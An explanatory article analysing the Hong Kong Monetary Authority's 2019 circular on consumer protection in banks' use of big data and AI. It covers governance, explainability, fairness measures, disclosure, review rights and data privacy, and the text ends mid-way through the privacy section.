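# The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's 2019 consumer protection principles for big data analytics and AI in banking

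## Where the circular came from and what force it has

On 5 November 2019 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), Hong Kong's banking regulator and de facto central bank, issued a four-page circular on protecting customers when banks use big data analytics and artificial intelligence. Alan Au, the HKMA's Executive Director for Banking Conduct, signed it. It went to the chief executives of all "authorized institutions", the legal term for the banks and deposit-taking companies that the HKMA has authorized. The circular contains 18 lettered expectations in four areas: governance and accountability, fairness, transparency and disclosure, and data privacy and protection.

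In its circular *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Big Data Analytics* (2019), the HKMA abbreviated big data analytics and artificial intelligence (AI) to BDAI but did not define the term. Roughly, big data analytics means searching large and varied collections of data, such as card transactions, for patterns, and AI covers software that makes predictions, answers questions or takes decisions, often after training on such data. The HKMA had surveyed banks in the third quarter of 2019 and found many of them adopting AI or planning to. It reported in a companion circular, *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that uses were spreading from services customers see, such as chatbots and personalised marketing, to internal work such as automating operations and managing cyber and fraud risk. Credit assessment, in which a model uses an applicant's data to estimate how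 likely they are to repay, has higher stakes for the customer. Expectation 2(e) of the consumer protection circular concerns automated lending decisions of this kind.

### A request from the banks and a text from the OECD

According to the HKMA, the idea came from the industry. The HKMA holds roundtables, under an initiative called Balanced and Responsive Supervision, where banks comment on its policies and point out emerging risks. At one of these, banks said they would welcome guiding principles on the consumer side of BDAI, which would, among other things, give customers more confidence in services that use it. The HKMA was moving in this direction anyway, having announced plans on 1 November for separate guidance on consumer protection in AI. The banks' request helps explain why the circular consists of principles, with few fixed requirements. The HKMA took the banks' feedback into account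 when drafting the circular, and ended it by inviting the industry to develop worked examples and explore joint work on consumer education.

The HKMA also drew on the "Updated Effective Approaches for Financial Consumer Protection in the Digital Age", a text from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. According to the OECD, the G20 group of large economies called for common principles on protecting financial consumers in February 2011 and endorsed a set that October. A task force then collected "effective approaches", or practical ways of carrying out each principle. The HKMA is an active member of that task force, according to its *Consumer Protection* page.

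The OECD (2018) published the task force's early thinking on digital finance while work on the new approaches was still under way. The task force concluded that the 2011 principles remained relevant, even if regulators needed new means of carrying them out. Several of its concerns reappear in the HKMA's list:

- Algorithms and chatbots might have discrimination built into them. Expectation 2(a) covers discrimination law.
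- Products that reach customers without a human intermediary should suit the financial literacy and needs of the people they target. Under 2(c) banks should consider customers' financial capabilities and digital literacy.
- Digital services should cater to vulnerable people and those unfamiliar with operating digitally. Expectation 2(b) protects access to basic banking.
- Consumers' consent should be explicit and verifiable. The HKMA's version, 4(c), calls for consent that is as clear and understandable as possible.

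The task force also listed "black boxes", systems whose workings nobody can follow, as a possible topic for later work. The HKMA tells banks in 1(b) that it will accept "no black-box excuse".

Some of the finished approaches appear in a consumer protection guide by the GSMA (2023), the trade association of mobile network operators, which took them from an OECD text that it dates to 2020. Two of them closely resemble parts of the circular. The OECD advises firms to treat algorithms like other financial models, with documentation, oversight, tests of the underlying assumptions, and expert and independent validation of the results. The HKMA likewise asks for a documented framework in 1(a) and validation before launch in 1(d), though 1(d) omits the word "independent". The OECD also recommends designing data protection into a product from the outset and keeping the minimum amount of personal data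 for the minimum time, and 4(b) expresses both ideas in almost the same words.

Despite that match, the source of the wording is uncertain. As the GSMA notes, the HKMA had already put both ideas to banks in a circular of 3 May 2019, and the OECD text that the GSMA quotes is later than either circular. The HKMA may have taken the wording from an earlier OECD version or from its own May circular. Other OECD approaches have no counterpart in the November circular because they are jobs for regulators, such as studying consumers' behavioural biases before writing disclosure rules and cooperating across borders on complaints.

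### The High-level Principles of 1 November 2019

A different part of the HKMA issued the companion circular four days earlier. Raymond Chan, Executive Director for Banking Supervision, signed it. Its 12 principles deal mainly with the risks AI poses to the bank itself. The two texts overlap by about half.

| Subject | High-level Principles | Consumer circular |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability of the board and senior management | 1 | Area 1 as a whole, 1(a) |
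| Explainable models | 3 | 1(b), 3(d) |
| Validation before launch and review afterwards | 5, 9 | 1(d) |
| Fairness and discrimination | 8 | Area 2 as a whole, 2(a) |
| Telling customers in advance that a service uses AI | 8 | 3(a) |
| Compliance with privacy law | 10 | 4(a) |
| Human intervention | 12 | 2(e) |
| Data quality | 4 | 1(d), briefly |
| Developers' expertise, audit logs, vendors, cybersecurity | 2, 6, 7, 11 | None |
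| Access to basic banking, customers' digital literacy | None | 2(b), 2(c) |
| Reviews of decisions, complaints and redress | None | 3(c) |
| Consumer education, plain communication | None | 3(e), 3(f) |
| Privacy by design, informed consent | None | 4(b), 4(c) |

The HKMA's High-level Principles cover the practical side of risk management, which the consumer circular omits. Under these principles, banks should hire and keep competent developers, and check the outside vendors who build systems for them. They should keep logs that let an investigator reconstruct what went wrong, and guard against attacks that corrupt a model's data. They should also be able to suspend an AI application promptly and fall back on staff or conventional processes. At the end of the circular, the HKMA tells banks to refer to the High-level Principles as well.

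Under the High-level Principles, banks tell customers that a service uses AI and what the risks are. The consumer circular adds that customers should be able to question a decision, ask for a review and, where appropriate, get an explanation of the data and factors behind it.

The two circulars differ even on subjects they share, so a bank that worked from only one would miss something. Principle 8 says AI-driven decisions should neither discriminate nor "unintentionally show bias" against any group of consumers. The corresponding expectation in the other circular, 2(a), is narrower and requires compliance with applicable laws, including those on discrimination. The opening words of the same area, however, also call for "ethical and fair outcomes". Principle 3 calls for models that are explainable to all relevant parties, whereas 1(b) requires only that the bank can understand them, and 3(d)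 covers explanations for customers.

### The Treat Customers Fairly Charter and the Code of Banking Practice

In expectation 1(c) the HKMA tells banks to follow, in their use of BDAI, the consumer protection principles of two older texts, just as they would with conventional products. The first is the *Treat Customers Fairly Charter* (2013), which the HKMA developed with the industry from good banking practice in Hong Kong and abroad and from the G20 principles of 2011. All 22 retail banks in Hong Kong signed it on 28 October 2013, as the HKMA announced in *Treat Customers Fairly Charter Launching Ceremony* (2013). They pledged to support five principles:

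1. Design products to meet customers' needs, and assess those needs and customers' financial capabilities before offering anything.
2. Explain key features, risks, terms and charges clearly, before, during and after the sale.
3. Keep promotional material accurate and understandable, and avoid misleading marketing.
4. Give customers reasonable channels for claims, complaints and redress, and put up no unreasonable barriers to switching banks.
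5. Offer the public reasonable access to basic banking services, with special attention to vulnerable groups, and help to promote financial literacy.

The Charter's stated purpose is "to complement, not change, current law or regulations" or the contracts between banks and their customers, so it gives customers no new legal claim. In a covering circular issued the same day, also titled *Treat Customers Fairly Charter* (2013), the HKMA told the boards and senior managers of the signing banks to be vigilant about whether their institutions met the principles. It only encouraged other authorized institutions to follow them, as far as they were relevant. The HKMA had discussed account fees with the banks while it worked on the Charter, and on the day of the signing several of them announced that they would not charge for dormant accounts and would exempt vulnerable customers from low-balance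 fees. By 2019 the HKMA no longer distinguished between signatories and other institutions, at least for BDAI, since 1(c) applies to every authorized institution.

The second text is the *Code of Banking Practice* (2023), a non-statutory code on dealings with customers. The Hong Kong Association of Banks and the DTC Association (for deposit-taking companies) issue the code, and the HKMA endorses it. The current edition took effect on 7 December 2023 and allowed six to 18 months for full compliance, so expectation 1(c) now refers banks to a later edition than the one in force when Au signed the circular.

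### What a bank risks by ignoring it

The circular contains no deadline, penalty or duty to report, and its usual verb is "should". The HKMA asks banks to take a risk-based approach, applying each expectation more or less strictly according to how risky the application is. It set no risk tiers and listed no high-risk uses, so the bank makes the first judgement. A chatbot that gives branch opening hours is clearly less risky than a model that turns down loan applications, but a marketing model that determines which customers see a cheap loan offer is harder to classify. The HKMA also lets banks apply the principles in the companion circular proportionately, explaining there that overly rigid requirements might inhibit the technology's development.

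Hong Kong's Banking Ordinance, the statute under which the HKMA supervises banks, allows the Monetary Authority (the official who heads the HKMA) to publish guidelines by notice in the government Gazette. The Monetary Authority also issues non-statutory guidance notes, which recommend standards that banks should aim to achieve, according to *The Legal and Supervisory Framework* (2026), a chapter of the HKMA's guide to authorization. The 2019 circular cites no power under the Ordinance and fits the description of a guidance note.

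Whether a guideline is statutory makes only a limited difference to its force. In the introduction to its *Supervisory Policy Manual* (2024), the HKMA writes that even statutory guidelines do not themselves have the force of law. It monitors compliance with both statutory and non-statutory guidelines, and a failure to follow either may call into question whether a bank still meets the minimum criteria for authorization. Only a breach of a statutory guideline may also contravene the Ordinance. The circular is not one of the Manual's modules, so these passages apply to it by analogy. So does the Manual's drafting convention for statutory guidelines, in which "should" typically marks a minimum standard and "should preferably" a recommended practice. On that reading, most of the circular's 18 expectations are minimum standards, and a few are less demanding, such as 4(b), under which banks need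 only "consider" privacy by design.

The HKMA has a stronger basis for enforcing expectation 1(c). To obtain and keep its authorization, a bank must satisfy the criteria in the Ordinance's Seventh Schedule. Paragraph 12 of that schedule requires it to carry on its business with integrity, prudence and competence, and in a way that does not harm depositors. In the next chapter of the same guide, the HKMA (2026) writes that failure to comply with recognised codes of conduct may raise doubts about integrity, and names the Code of Banking Practice and the Charter as examples. The HKMA could therefore object under the Charter if a bank's screening model shut vulnerable people out of basic accounts without good reason, even without the 2019 circular.

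When deciding how to respond to a breach, the HKMA considers how serious it was, whether it was deliberate, and whether it could harm depositors or potential depositors. The last test does not fit credit models well, because a wrongly rejected applicant is denied a loan but does not lose a deposit.

The HKMA can put pressure on a bank without acting against its licence. Its examiners normally visit major locally incorporated institutions at least once a year, and those incorporated elsewhere at least once every four to five years. They report weaknesses, recommend remedies and check that the bank carries them out. Each bank also has an independent internal party assess its compliance with the Code of Banking Practice, and reports the results to the HKMA. The circular did not set up a similar assessment for BDAI.

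If persuasion fails, the Monetary Authority can attach conditions to a bank's authorization, including restrictions on its business. The bank has a right to be heard first and can appeal to Hong Kong's Chief Executive in Council. Revocation is the last resort. For a bank that manages its liquidity badly, for example, the HKMA describes prompt discussion, then remedial action, then further steps that end in revocation. A lapse in one AI system would presumably have to be grave or persistent to lead to revocation.

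In *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines to banks*, a South China Morning Post report on later HKMA guidance, Xinmei Shen described the AI guidelines of Hong Kong's regulators in general as non-binding, while noting that the 2019 principles still largely applied. The circular is non-binding in legal form, since it creates no offence and gives customers no right to sue. But a bank that disregards it could still face consequences, because the HKMA also examines banks and can restrict their business. Some of the circular's expectations also restate duties that already bind banks, including compliance with discrimination law in 2(a) and with the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, Hong Kong's data protection statute, in 4(a).

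## Accountability, fairness and the link to the Treat Customers Fairly Charter

The governance area of the circular begins with the board and senior management, who "remain accountable for all the BDAI-driven decisions and processes". The HKMA had explained in its High-level Principles four days earlier that some applications learn from experience and may make decisions on a bank's behalf, so the board and senior management should appreciate that they are still accountable for the outcome.

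Expectation 1(a) is that banks have a documented framework of governance, oversight and accountability. The HKMA does not specify the framework's contents, but in Principle 1 of the companion circular it tells banks to define the roles of the "three lines of defence". In most banks, these are the staff who run a business, the risk and compliance staff who check them, and the internal auditors who check both. For a credit model, a bank might name the lending team that owns it, the risk team that can block it and the auditors who review their work. The bank remains responsible for a model it buys from a vendor, because the current Code of Banking Practice makes banks accountable for their third-party service providers.

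This is easier for a large bank, which already employs people in each role. Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, reported that smaller banks could face challenges with model governance as they adopt agentic AI, software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. The 2019 circular gives them little relief for their size. Its risk-based approach depends on how risky the application is, so a small bank with an automated lending model has about as much to document as a large one.

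### "No black-box excuse"

A traditional credit scorecard adds and subtracts points for facts such as income and missed payments, so a loan officer can trace a refusal to specific items. A neural network or a combination of thousands of decision trees may predict defaults better, but nobody can trace its decisions in the same way. Expectation 1(b) calls for an "appropriate level of explainability" and for models that the bank itself can understand, though it does not ban these more complex models. The words "no black-box excuse" mean that a bank cannot defend a bad outcome by citing the complexity of its software.

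Under Principle 3 of the High-level Principles, models should be explainable to "relevant parties", who could include auditors, examiners and customers. Principle 3 also covers the design phase, when banks should work on explainability to a degree that matches the importance of the application. If only 1(b) applied, a bank could satisfy the HKMA with a model that its own specialists understood but its customers did not, though not with a model that only the vendor understood.

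The HKMA does not say what counts as understanding. A bank may know which data a model uses and how well it predicts overall, yet be unable to say why the model turned down a particular applicant. Developers often explain individual decisions with a second, simpler model that approximates the first, but the approximation can be wrong for the decision in dispute. The word "appropriate" leaves the bank to decide whether such an explanation is good enough for a mortgage refusal.

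The HKMA's chief executive, Eddie Yue, said in September 2026 that it was building a toolkit with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi central bank. Banks and regulators would use the toolkit to assess whether a particular AI application is reliable, as 香港中通社 reported in *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026). Yue hoped to release it early in 2027.

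Raymond Chan, who signed the High-level Principles and has since moved to enforcement and anti-money laundering, took the same line at the Asian Financial Forum in January 2026. The Standard (2026) reported him as saying that the HKMA will never accept the excuse that a machine caused problems with a bank's internal controls. Chan was speaking about agentic AI and fraud, where applications no longer only assist but "sometimes make decisions", in the newspaper's paraphrase. His remark concerns controls more than explanations, since understanding a model perfectly would not excuse a bank that let it run unchecked. At the same event, Chris Yip of Bank of China (Hong Kong) said agentic AI saves time and resources but makes it more important to find people who understand in depth how the models work.

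### The Charter as the standard for a model

Under 1(c), a service run by a model has to meet the same consumer protection standards as a conventional one. If a bank's staff should assess a customer's needs before offering a loan, the bank should make sure that an app does so too. 1(c) covers the Charter, the Code and "other applicable regulatory requirements". BDAI applications should also be consistent with the bank's corporate values and ethical standards. The Code now also calls for fair treatment at all stages of the relationship, "in particular, where digital technology is adopted".

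The circular incorporates the Charter as a whole and also has its own expectations that correspond, loosely in places, to each of the five principles.

| Charter principle | Circular | Main difference in the circular |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customers' needs and financial capabilities | 2(c) | Adds digital literacy |
| 2. Key features, risks, terms and charges | 3(a) | Concerns the use of BDAI and its risks, not charges |
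| 3. Accurate and understandable material | 3(f) | Concerns customer communications in general, with no separate warning against misleading marketing |
| 4. Complaints and redress | 3(c) | Adds reviews of a model's decisions, omits barriers to switching banks |
| 5. Access to basic banking, financial education | 2(b), 3(e) | Education concerns BDAI in particular, and vulnerable groups go unmentioned |

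The circular covers validation, explainability and the handling of data, for which the Charter has no equivalent. A model differs most from a human employee in these areas. A manager can ask a loan officer for reasons, and an officer who misjudges applicants does so one at a time, while a faulty model can repeat the same mistake on every application it receives.

The circular does not repeat the promise about switching banks in Principle 4 of the Charter, so a compliance officer who worked only from the circular's own list would miss it. The omission matters because a bank can train a model to predict which customers are about to leave, and might then offer them a better rate or add extra steps when they ask to close an account. Adding steps would still breach 1(c), because it would conflict with the Charter and with the Code, which asks banks to let customers switch "easily and at reasonable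 and disclosed costs".

The texts also apply to different institutions. The Charter binds only the banks that pledged to support it, and its fifth principle applies only to those that serve the mass retail market, whereas 2(b) applies to every authorized institution. The Code goes further by also covering subsidiaries and affiliates that an authorized institution controls, if they provide banking services such as lending and no Hong Kong financial regulator supervises them.

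### Validation before launch and reviews after

Expectation 1(d) calls for "proper validation" before a bank launches an application and continuing reviews afterwards, to establish that the models, data and results are reliable, fair, accurate and relevant. The High-level Principles say that an independent party, such as the second or third line of defence or an outside consultant, should preferably do this work. They also say that an application that learns from live data may change its behaviour after launch, so the bank may need to validate it again. Even a model that never changes can become less accurate as conditions change. For example, one trained on borrowers' records from years of low interest rates may misjudge who can repay when rates are high.

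Lending models are also hard to validate because a bank finds out which approved borrowers default but seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model that wrongly rejects a whole class of good borrowers can therefore look accurate in every review. Lenders can partly correct for this, for example by approving a small random sample of applicants just below the cutoff, though this leads to some extra defaults. The HKMA leaves the method to the bank.

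Because 1(d) includes fairness among the things to validate, the bank needs a way to measure it. The circular's second area, on fairness, is the natural place to look for one.

### Which customers discrimination law protects

Expectation 2(a) does not name the discrimination laws that banks should comply with, but Hong Kong has four, covering sex, disability, family status and race. The HKMA has been reminding banks of them for decades. The HKMA's *Sex Discrimination Ordinance and Disability Discrimination Ordinance* (1996) advised institutions to review their policies before those two laws took effect. Its *Banking Services for Ethnic Minorities* (2014) responded to reports that members of some ethnic minorities had struggled to open accounts. It warned that a bank that refused or delayed applications because of ethnic status would act against Principle 5 of the Charter and risk breaching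 the Race Discrimination Ordinance.

None of the four ordinances covers age or sexual orientation as such. The race law covers race, colour, descent and ethnic origin but not nationality, citizenship or Hong Kong residency, according to SCMP's report on complaints against banks, *Hong Kong's equalities watchdog for first time tackles banks' treatment*. A bank could therefore comply with 2(a), as far as these laws go, and still run a model that marks down older applicants or holders of certain passports.

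Two other texts partly fill this gap. Under section 10.4 of the Code, banks should not discriminate "simply on the ground of" family status, sexuality, age or race, in addition to what the law requires. Separate ordinances now cover family status and race, so the Code adds only age and sexuality. The HKMA also wrote in 2014 that banks should have valid reasons for rejecting an application and should not decide "purely on the basis of race or nationality". Both texts apply to BDAI through 1(c), so an age rule that 2(a) would allow may still breach 1(c).

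The words "simply" and "purely" suit a human decision better than a statistical one. A clerk who turns away everyone over 65 discriminates simply on the ground of age, but a model that gives age a small weight among 50 other variables arguably does not, even if that weight decides the outcome for thousands of people. Even if a bank leaves such a variable out, other data can stand in for it. The length of a credit history correlates with age, and the language a customer chooses in an app may correlate with ethnic origin. The four ordinances also prohibit indirect discrimination, where a uniform condition puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the provider cannot justify it, so a bank may have to justify using such substitutes. For age, which the ordinances do not cover, the bank would have only the Code's looser wording to go by.

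Principle 8 of the High-level Principles would also cover age and nationality, since it applies to any group of consumers. The HKMA later used similar language for generative AI when, as Shen reported, it told banks that models should not disadvantage certain consumer groups.

### Access, needs, variables and manual intervention

Under expectation 2(b), banks should not "unjustifiably" deny access to basic banking. The 2014 circular gives an idea of what this involves. The HKMA wanted banks to be flexible about documents, for instance by accepting partial proof and starting to process an application while the customer found the rest. An automated system that rejects every incomplete form would remove that flexibility even if it did not use race as a factor. Under the current Code, a bank that declines to open an account should also give its reasons, except in special circumstances such as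 suspected illegality, and review the decision if the applicant asks.

Under 2(c), banks take account of customers' financial capabilities, situation and needs, including their digital literacy. This applies most obviously to marketing. A model trained to find the people most likely to accept a loan offer may well pick out those who are short of money, who are also the ones a loan could hurt. Under the Code, banks should show restraint in promoting loans by direct mail. Together, the two provisions suggest that a bank should not judge a marketing model by its acceptance rate alone.

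Under expectation 2(d), models should be robust and should have "appropriately weighed all relevant variables". The Code lists some variables that may be relevant to credit decisions: past dealings with the customer, income and expenditure, assets and liabilities, and information from credit reference agencies. It does not say how to weigh them. A machine-learning model's weights come from fitting past data, and a good fit does not by itself show that the weights are appropriate.

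Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, a response that Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, sent to the HKMA in November 2026, illustrates the difference with an invented case. An applicant earns HK$24,000 a month in salary and HK$6,000 from a continuing services contract, and the loan requires HK$30,000 of eligible income. In one version, the bank's agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between the applicant's own accounts, and a human reviewer corrects the error. In the other, the agent correctly applies the bank's rule, which excludes income from contracts that the client can end at less than 90 days' notice, and this contract requires only 30. The applicant accepts the calculation but asks why a short notice period should reduce HK$6,000 to zero, and the reviewer cannot find a documented reason. In this second version,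 the bank fully understands its system, as 1(b) requires, but rechecking the sum would not settle whether it has weighed the income appropriately under 2(d).

Under the last item, 2(e), banks should ensure "the possibility of manual intervention to mitigate irresponsible lending decisions where necessary", for example where an automated decision carries higher risks or impacts. Irresponsible lending ordinarily means lending to people who cannot afford to repay, and 2(e) does not mention the opposite mistake of refusing someone who would have repaid. The word "impacts" might support a broader reading, since a refused mortgage has a large impact on the applicant, but the intervention still has to mitigate irresponsible lending. A wrongly refused customer has to rely on 3(c), under which customers can request a review.

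A bank can set its system to send risky approvals to a loan officer before it lends any money, but a review under 3(c) begins only when the customer asks for one. Many customers will not ask, especially if they assume the computer was right. Refused applicants also tend to be missing from the evidence used in validation, so wrongful refusals are the error that a bank following areas 1 and 2 is least likely to catch.

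### A test of "fair outcomes"

The first sentence of area 2 calls for "objective, consistent, ethical and fair outcomes" but defines none of the four adjectives. In a hypothetical example, not taken from the HKMA's paper, two groups of 1,000 people each apply for the same loan. In Group A, 800 would repay, and in Group B, 600 would. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people. Alternatively, the lender could approve 700 in each group, starting with the applicants most likely to repay.

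| | Perfect predictor: A | Perfect predictor: B | Equal approvals: A | Equal approvals: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 600 | 700 | 700 |
| Good borrowers refused | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Loans that default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The perfect predictor treats every individual correctly, but 80% of Group A and only 60% of Group B get loans. The equal-approvals policy closes that gap by refusing 100 people in Group A who would have repaid and lending to 100 in Group B who will default and may end up with debts and a damaged credit record.

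Most of the HKMA's wording supports the perfect predictor. The predictor is objective because it depends only on repayment, and consistent because applicants with the same prospects get the same answer. The 100 defaulting loans look like the irresponsible lending that 2(e) is meant to prevent. If the groups differ by race or sex, a stricter cutoff for Group A could itself breach the discrimination laws behind 2(a). The words "ethical" and "fair", and Principle 8's concern with groups, count against the predictor. If Group B repays less often because lenders have long charged its members higher interest, a policy that takes repayment rates as given continues that disadvantage. Even so, making 100 loans that will default is a poor remedy, and a bank could do more for Group B with smaller or cheaper loans.

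The wording gives much less guidance when a model makes mistakes, as real models do. Suppose a model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default in each of two groups. It approves 760 people in Group A, of whom 40 default, and 620 in Group B, of whom 80 default. Borrowers who would repay have the same chance of approval in either group, but about 5% of the approved loans in Group A fail, compared with about 13% in Group B. To equalise the default rates, the bank would have to be stricter with Group B, and it would then refuse more of that group's good borrowers. "Consistent" could describe equal treatment of good borrowers or equal default rates, and the bank cannot have both here.

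The HKMA has good reasons to leave this choice to banks. Any single measure it imposed would rule out other reasonable ones, and the right measure may depend on the product, because wrongly refusing someone a basic account does more harm than wrongly refusing them a third credit card. A mandatory formula would also be the kind of rigid requirement the HKMA wanted to avoid. Measuring gaps between groups also requires data on who belongs to each group. A compulsory test would push banks to collect data such as customers' ethnic origin, which they may have no other reason to ask for, and this is hard to reconcile with the advice in 4(b) to hold as little data as possible.

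The argument against leaving fairness undefined is that banks can too easily meet the standard. Two banks could adopt opposite measures of fairness and both report fair outcomes under 1(d), and neither their customers nor the HKMA could easily compare them. A bank could also run several tests and keep the one that its model passes. Its commercial interests will influence the choice, because its accounts show losses from defaults but not the good borrowers it turned away.

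The objections apply more to a bank leaving its choice of fairness measure unrecorded than to its being free to choose. Before testing a model, a bank could record its measure and its reasons in the framework that 1(a) already requires. Examiners could then hold the bank to that measure and question a weak one, without the HKMA having to prescribe a formula for every product. The circular does not explicitly ask for this, but "established and documented" leaves room for the HKMA to expect it.

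## What customers must be told and how their data must be protected

Validation tends to miss customers whom a model wrongly refuses, so they often have to spot the mistake themselves. To do so, they need to know that the bank used a model, find out what drove the decision and have someone review it. The third area of the HKMA's circular, on transparency and disclosure, treats meeting each of these needs as a separate duty for banks.

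| | Disclosure, 3(a) | Explanation, 3(d) | Review, 3(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before the service | On request and "where appropriate" | On request |
| What the customer gets | Notice that the service uses BDAI, and of the risks | The types of data, and the factors or the model's workings | A second look at the decision |
| Fraud and money laundering systems | Included | Exempt | Included, on the wording |

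A bank can perform one of these duties and neglect the others. For example, it might tell an applicant that its app uses AI but not explain why it rejected her. It might also explain the rejection in detail without reconsidering it, or reverse the decision without telling her what went wrong.

### Before the customer uses the service

Under 3(a), banks should make clear in advance that a service is "powered by BDAI technology", and what the risks are. This is simple for a chatbot but harder for a loan if a model calculates a score and an officer then decides, because the HKMA does not specify how large a part the model must play in a service for disclosure to apply. If officers nearly always follow the score, the bank would be safer to disclose the model's use. Banks also choose which risks to mention. A useful notice might warn that the model can misjudge people with irregular incomes. Customers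 have no right under 3(a) to have a person decide instead. The HKMA first raised that option in 2024, for generative AI.

Expectation 3(b) is that customers should be able to understand how the bank uses their data. The Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance (PDPO) already obliges organisations to state why they collect data, but a stated purpose may reveal little about what a bank infers. In *Application of Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance and Best Practices for Fintech Firms*, Lam (2019), then Hong Kong's deputy privacy commissioner, gave an example from a US Federal Trade Commission report. Banks lowered the credit scores of everyone who shopped at a certain store because many of its customers had not repaid on time. The customers knew nothing about the scoring method, which was unfair to those who did repay. A bank in Hong Kong might satisfy the PDPO by stating that it uses card transactions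 to assess credit. To meet 3(b), it should arguably add that where customers shop can affect their scores.

### A refused loan

Suppose a customer applies for a HK$100,000 loan in her bank's app, and the bank uses a model to reject her application within a minute. The bank may not have asked for a payslip. In May 2018, the HKMA began to let banks use new technology instead of proof of income for a portion of their personal lending, according to Charltons' *HKMA Circular on Credit Risk Management for Personal Lending Business* (2018). The model may therefore have used data that she did not expect to matter, such as the timing of payments into her account.

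Under 3(d), an applicant can ask what types of data the bank used, and "what factors or how the models affect" the decision. The word "or" apparently lets the bank choose between naming the factors and describing the model. The bank could reply that a statistical model had analysed her income, repayment history and transactions. That might be enough for 3(d), but she would not know what to correct or change. The words "where appropriate" give the bank further discretion, perhaps to protect a commercially valuable model or to stop applicants from gaming it.

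Lenders in the United States have less discretion because they must disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit. The Federal Trade Commission does not accept "your score was too low" as a reason, according to SCL's *AI, financial services and protecting the consumer*. An acceptable reason would be that the applicant had fallen behind on her debts or had too few credit references. Hong Kong banks may be equally specific, and the risk-based approach favours doing so for a decision as important as a loan.

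The applicant can learn a little more if the bank consulted a credit reference agency, a company that collects people's borrowing records. The bank should tell her that it considered her credit report, according to a factsheet on the *Code of Practice on Consumer Credit Data* by the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), who oversees the PDPO. She can then get a free copy of the report, according to *Got rejected?*, a page from the credit reference agency TransUnion. She may find an error that she can have corrected, but the report will not show how much weight the bank's model gave to each item.

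She can also request a review under 3(c). The HKMA does not specify whether a person must carry it out, how long it may take or whether she can submit new information. The wording even allows a bank to run the same model again on the same data, which would be pointless. Two months earlier, Lam had suggested a firmer policy that would require human review of automated decisions with a negative impact on customers. FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* notes that a customer who can speak to a decision-maker may be able to explain where an inference was wrong. She might point out, for example, that she had no salary for two months because she was on maternity leave.

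She can do this only if she knows that the missing salary counted against her. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, warns that a system too complex to explain may also be too complex to contest or review, because a customer facing hundreds of variables may not know which to object to. A vague explanation under 3(d) therefore weakens the review under 3(c), even though the duties are separate.

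If the review fails, the applicant can complain. Under 3(c), complaint and redress procedures should be accessible and fair. The Code of Banking Practice says banks should acknowledge a complaint within seven days, respond within 30 and normally give a full response within 60. In monetary disputes they should also mention outside services such as the Financial Dispute Resolution Centre, though it is unclear whether losing only the chance of a loan counts as one. Banks should look for recurring and systemic problems when they investigate. This is especially useful with a model, because other applicants with similar records may have received the same wrong answer.

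### A blocked account

Suppose a man sells his car for HK$80,000 and a fraud-detection model flags the payment. The bank blocks his account the day before his rent is due, and he asks why. Under 3(d), the bank need not explain, because the HKMA exempts systems that monitor or prevent fraud, money laundering or terrorist financing.

The HKMA gives no reason in the circular for the exemption, but it is probably there because explanations would help criminals. A fraudster who learns that payments above a certain size trigger a check can send smaller ones. Hong Kong law also prohibits "tipping off", which means disclosing something likely to prejudice an investigation after someone has reported suspected money laundering.

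The harm falls on honest customers, who can easily outnumber the criminals among those flagged. Suppose criminals use 1,000 of a bank's million accounts. A model that catches 90% of the criminal accounts and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would flag 900 criminal accounts and 9,990 honest ones. About 92% of the flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. The bank can reduce the harm by having staff check each flag before they block an account. But a customer who does not know which payment looked suspicious may not think to offer a document that explains it, such as the sale contract for a car.

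As worded, the exemption covers only explanations. The HKMA attached no such limit to 3(c), so the customer can still request a review. The HKMA (2024) reprinted both expectations unchanged in an annex. A review can help even if the bank will not discuss its grounds, because the reviewer can examine evidence that the customer cannot see. The reviewer could also ask him to document all his large payments in recent months, which would lead him to produce the sale contract without revealing what triggered the flag.

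The current Code supports this reading. It says a bank that blocks an account should notify the customer in writing and give the reason, unless there are exceptional circumstances such as suspected illegal activity. The bank should also have a mechanism for reviewing the decision on request, and the exception does not clearly cover such reviews. The Hong Kong Government's (2023) summary of the Code's changes also lists channels for requesting reviews of account decisions.

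The Code also gives customers a stronger claim to reasons. Its exception depends on what the bank suspects about the account, so once staff have cleared the man, the bank should arguably tell him why it blocked him. The exemption in 3(d) covers a type of system, so it applies even when the customer is innocent, but it does not forbid the bank to explain.

Neither text sets a deadline for the review, and an answer after 30 days would come too late to help with the rent. Banks must still report on their compliance with the Code. The HKMA's form, *Self Assessment of Compliance with Code of Banking Practice* (2025), covers the period from 10 December 2024 to the end of 2025. Banks had to submit it by 31 March 2026, with plans to fix any failings, according to Timothy Loh's *Self-Assessment of Compliance with the Code of Banking Practice 2025* (2025).

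Under the exemption, if the bank turned down the loan applicant because a fraud check suggested a stolen identity, it would owe her no explanation under 3(d). She could not tell from a bare refusal whether the fraud check or the credit model was responsible. To avoid applying the exemption to ordinary credit decisions, a bank could record which system caused each refusal and explain every refusal that came from the credit model.

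### Education and plain language

Under 3(e), banks should carry out "appropriate" consumer education about BDAI, and under 3(f) their communications should be clear and simple. The HKMA sets no test for either, but the Code is more specific about communications. Terms and conditions should normally be available in plain Chinese and English. Before introducing the screens on which customers apply for most products, banks should also test the font size, the prominence of important information and how easily customers understand it.

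A simple disclosure can still be useless to a loan applicant, such as "We use advanced technology to serve you better." A bank could instead write, "A computer model will decide your application using your account history, and you can ask us to review its decision." This is nearly as simple, and it covers the model, the data and what the customer can do next.

### What the privacy law requires

The fourth area of the circular concerns customer data. Under 4(a), banks whose BDAI applications process personal data should comply with the PDPO, the PCPD's codes of practice and any other applicable rules, local or overseas. The PDPO contains six Data Protection Principles, which the PCPD's *Ethical Accountability Framework for Hong Kong, China* summarises along these lines:

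1. Collect data lawfully and fairly, take no more than the purpose requires, and tell people the purpose and who may receive the data.
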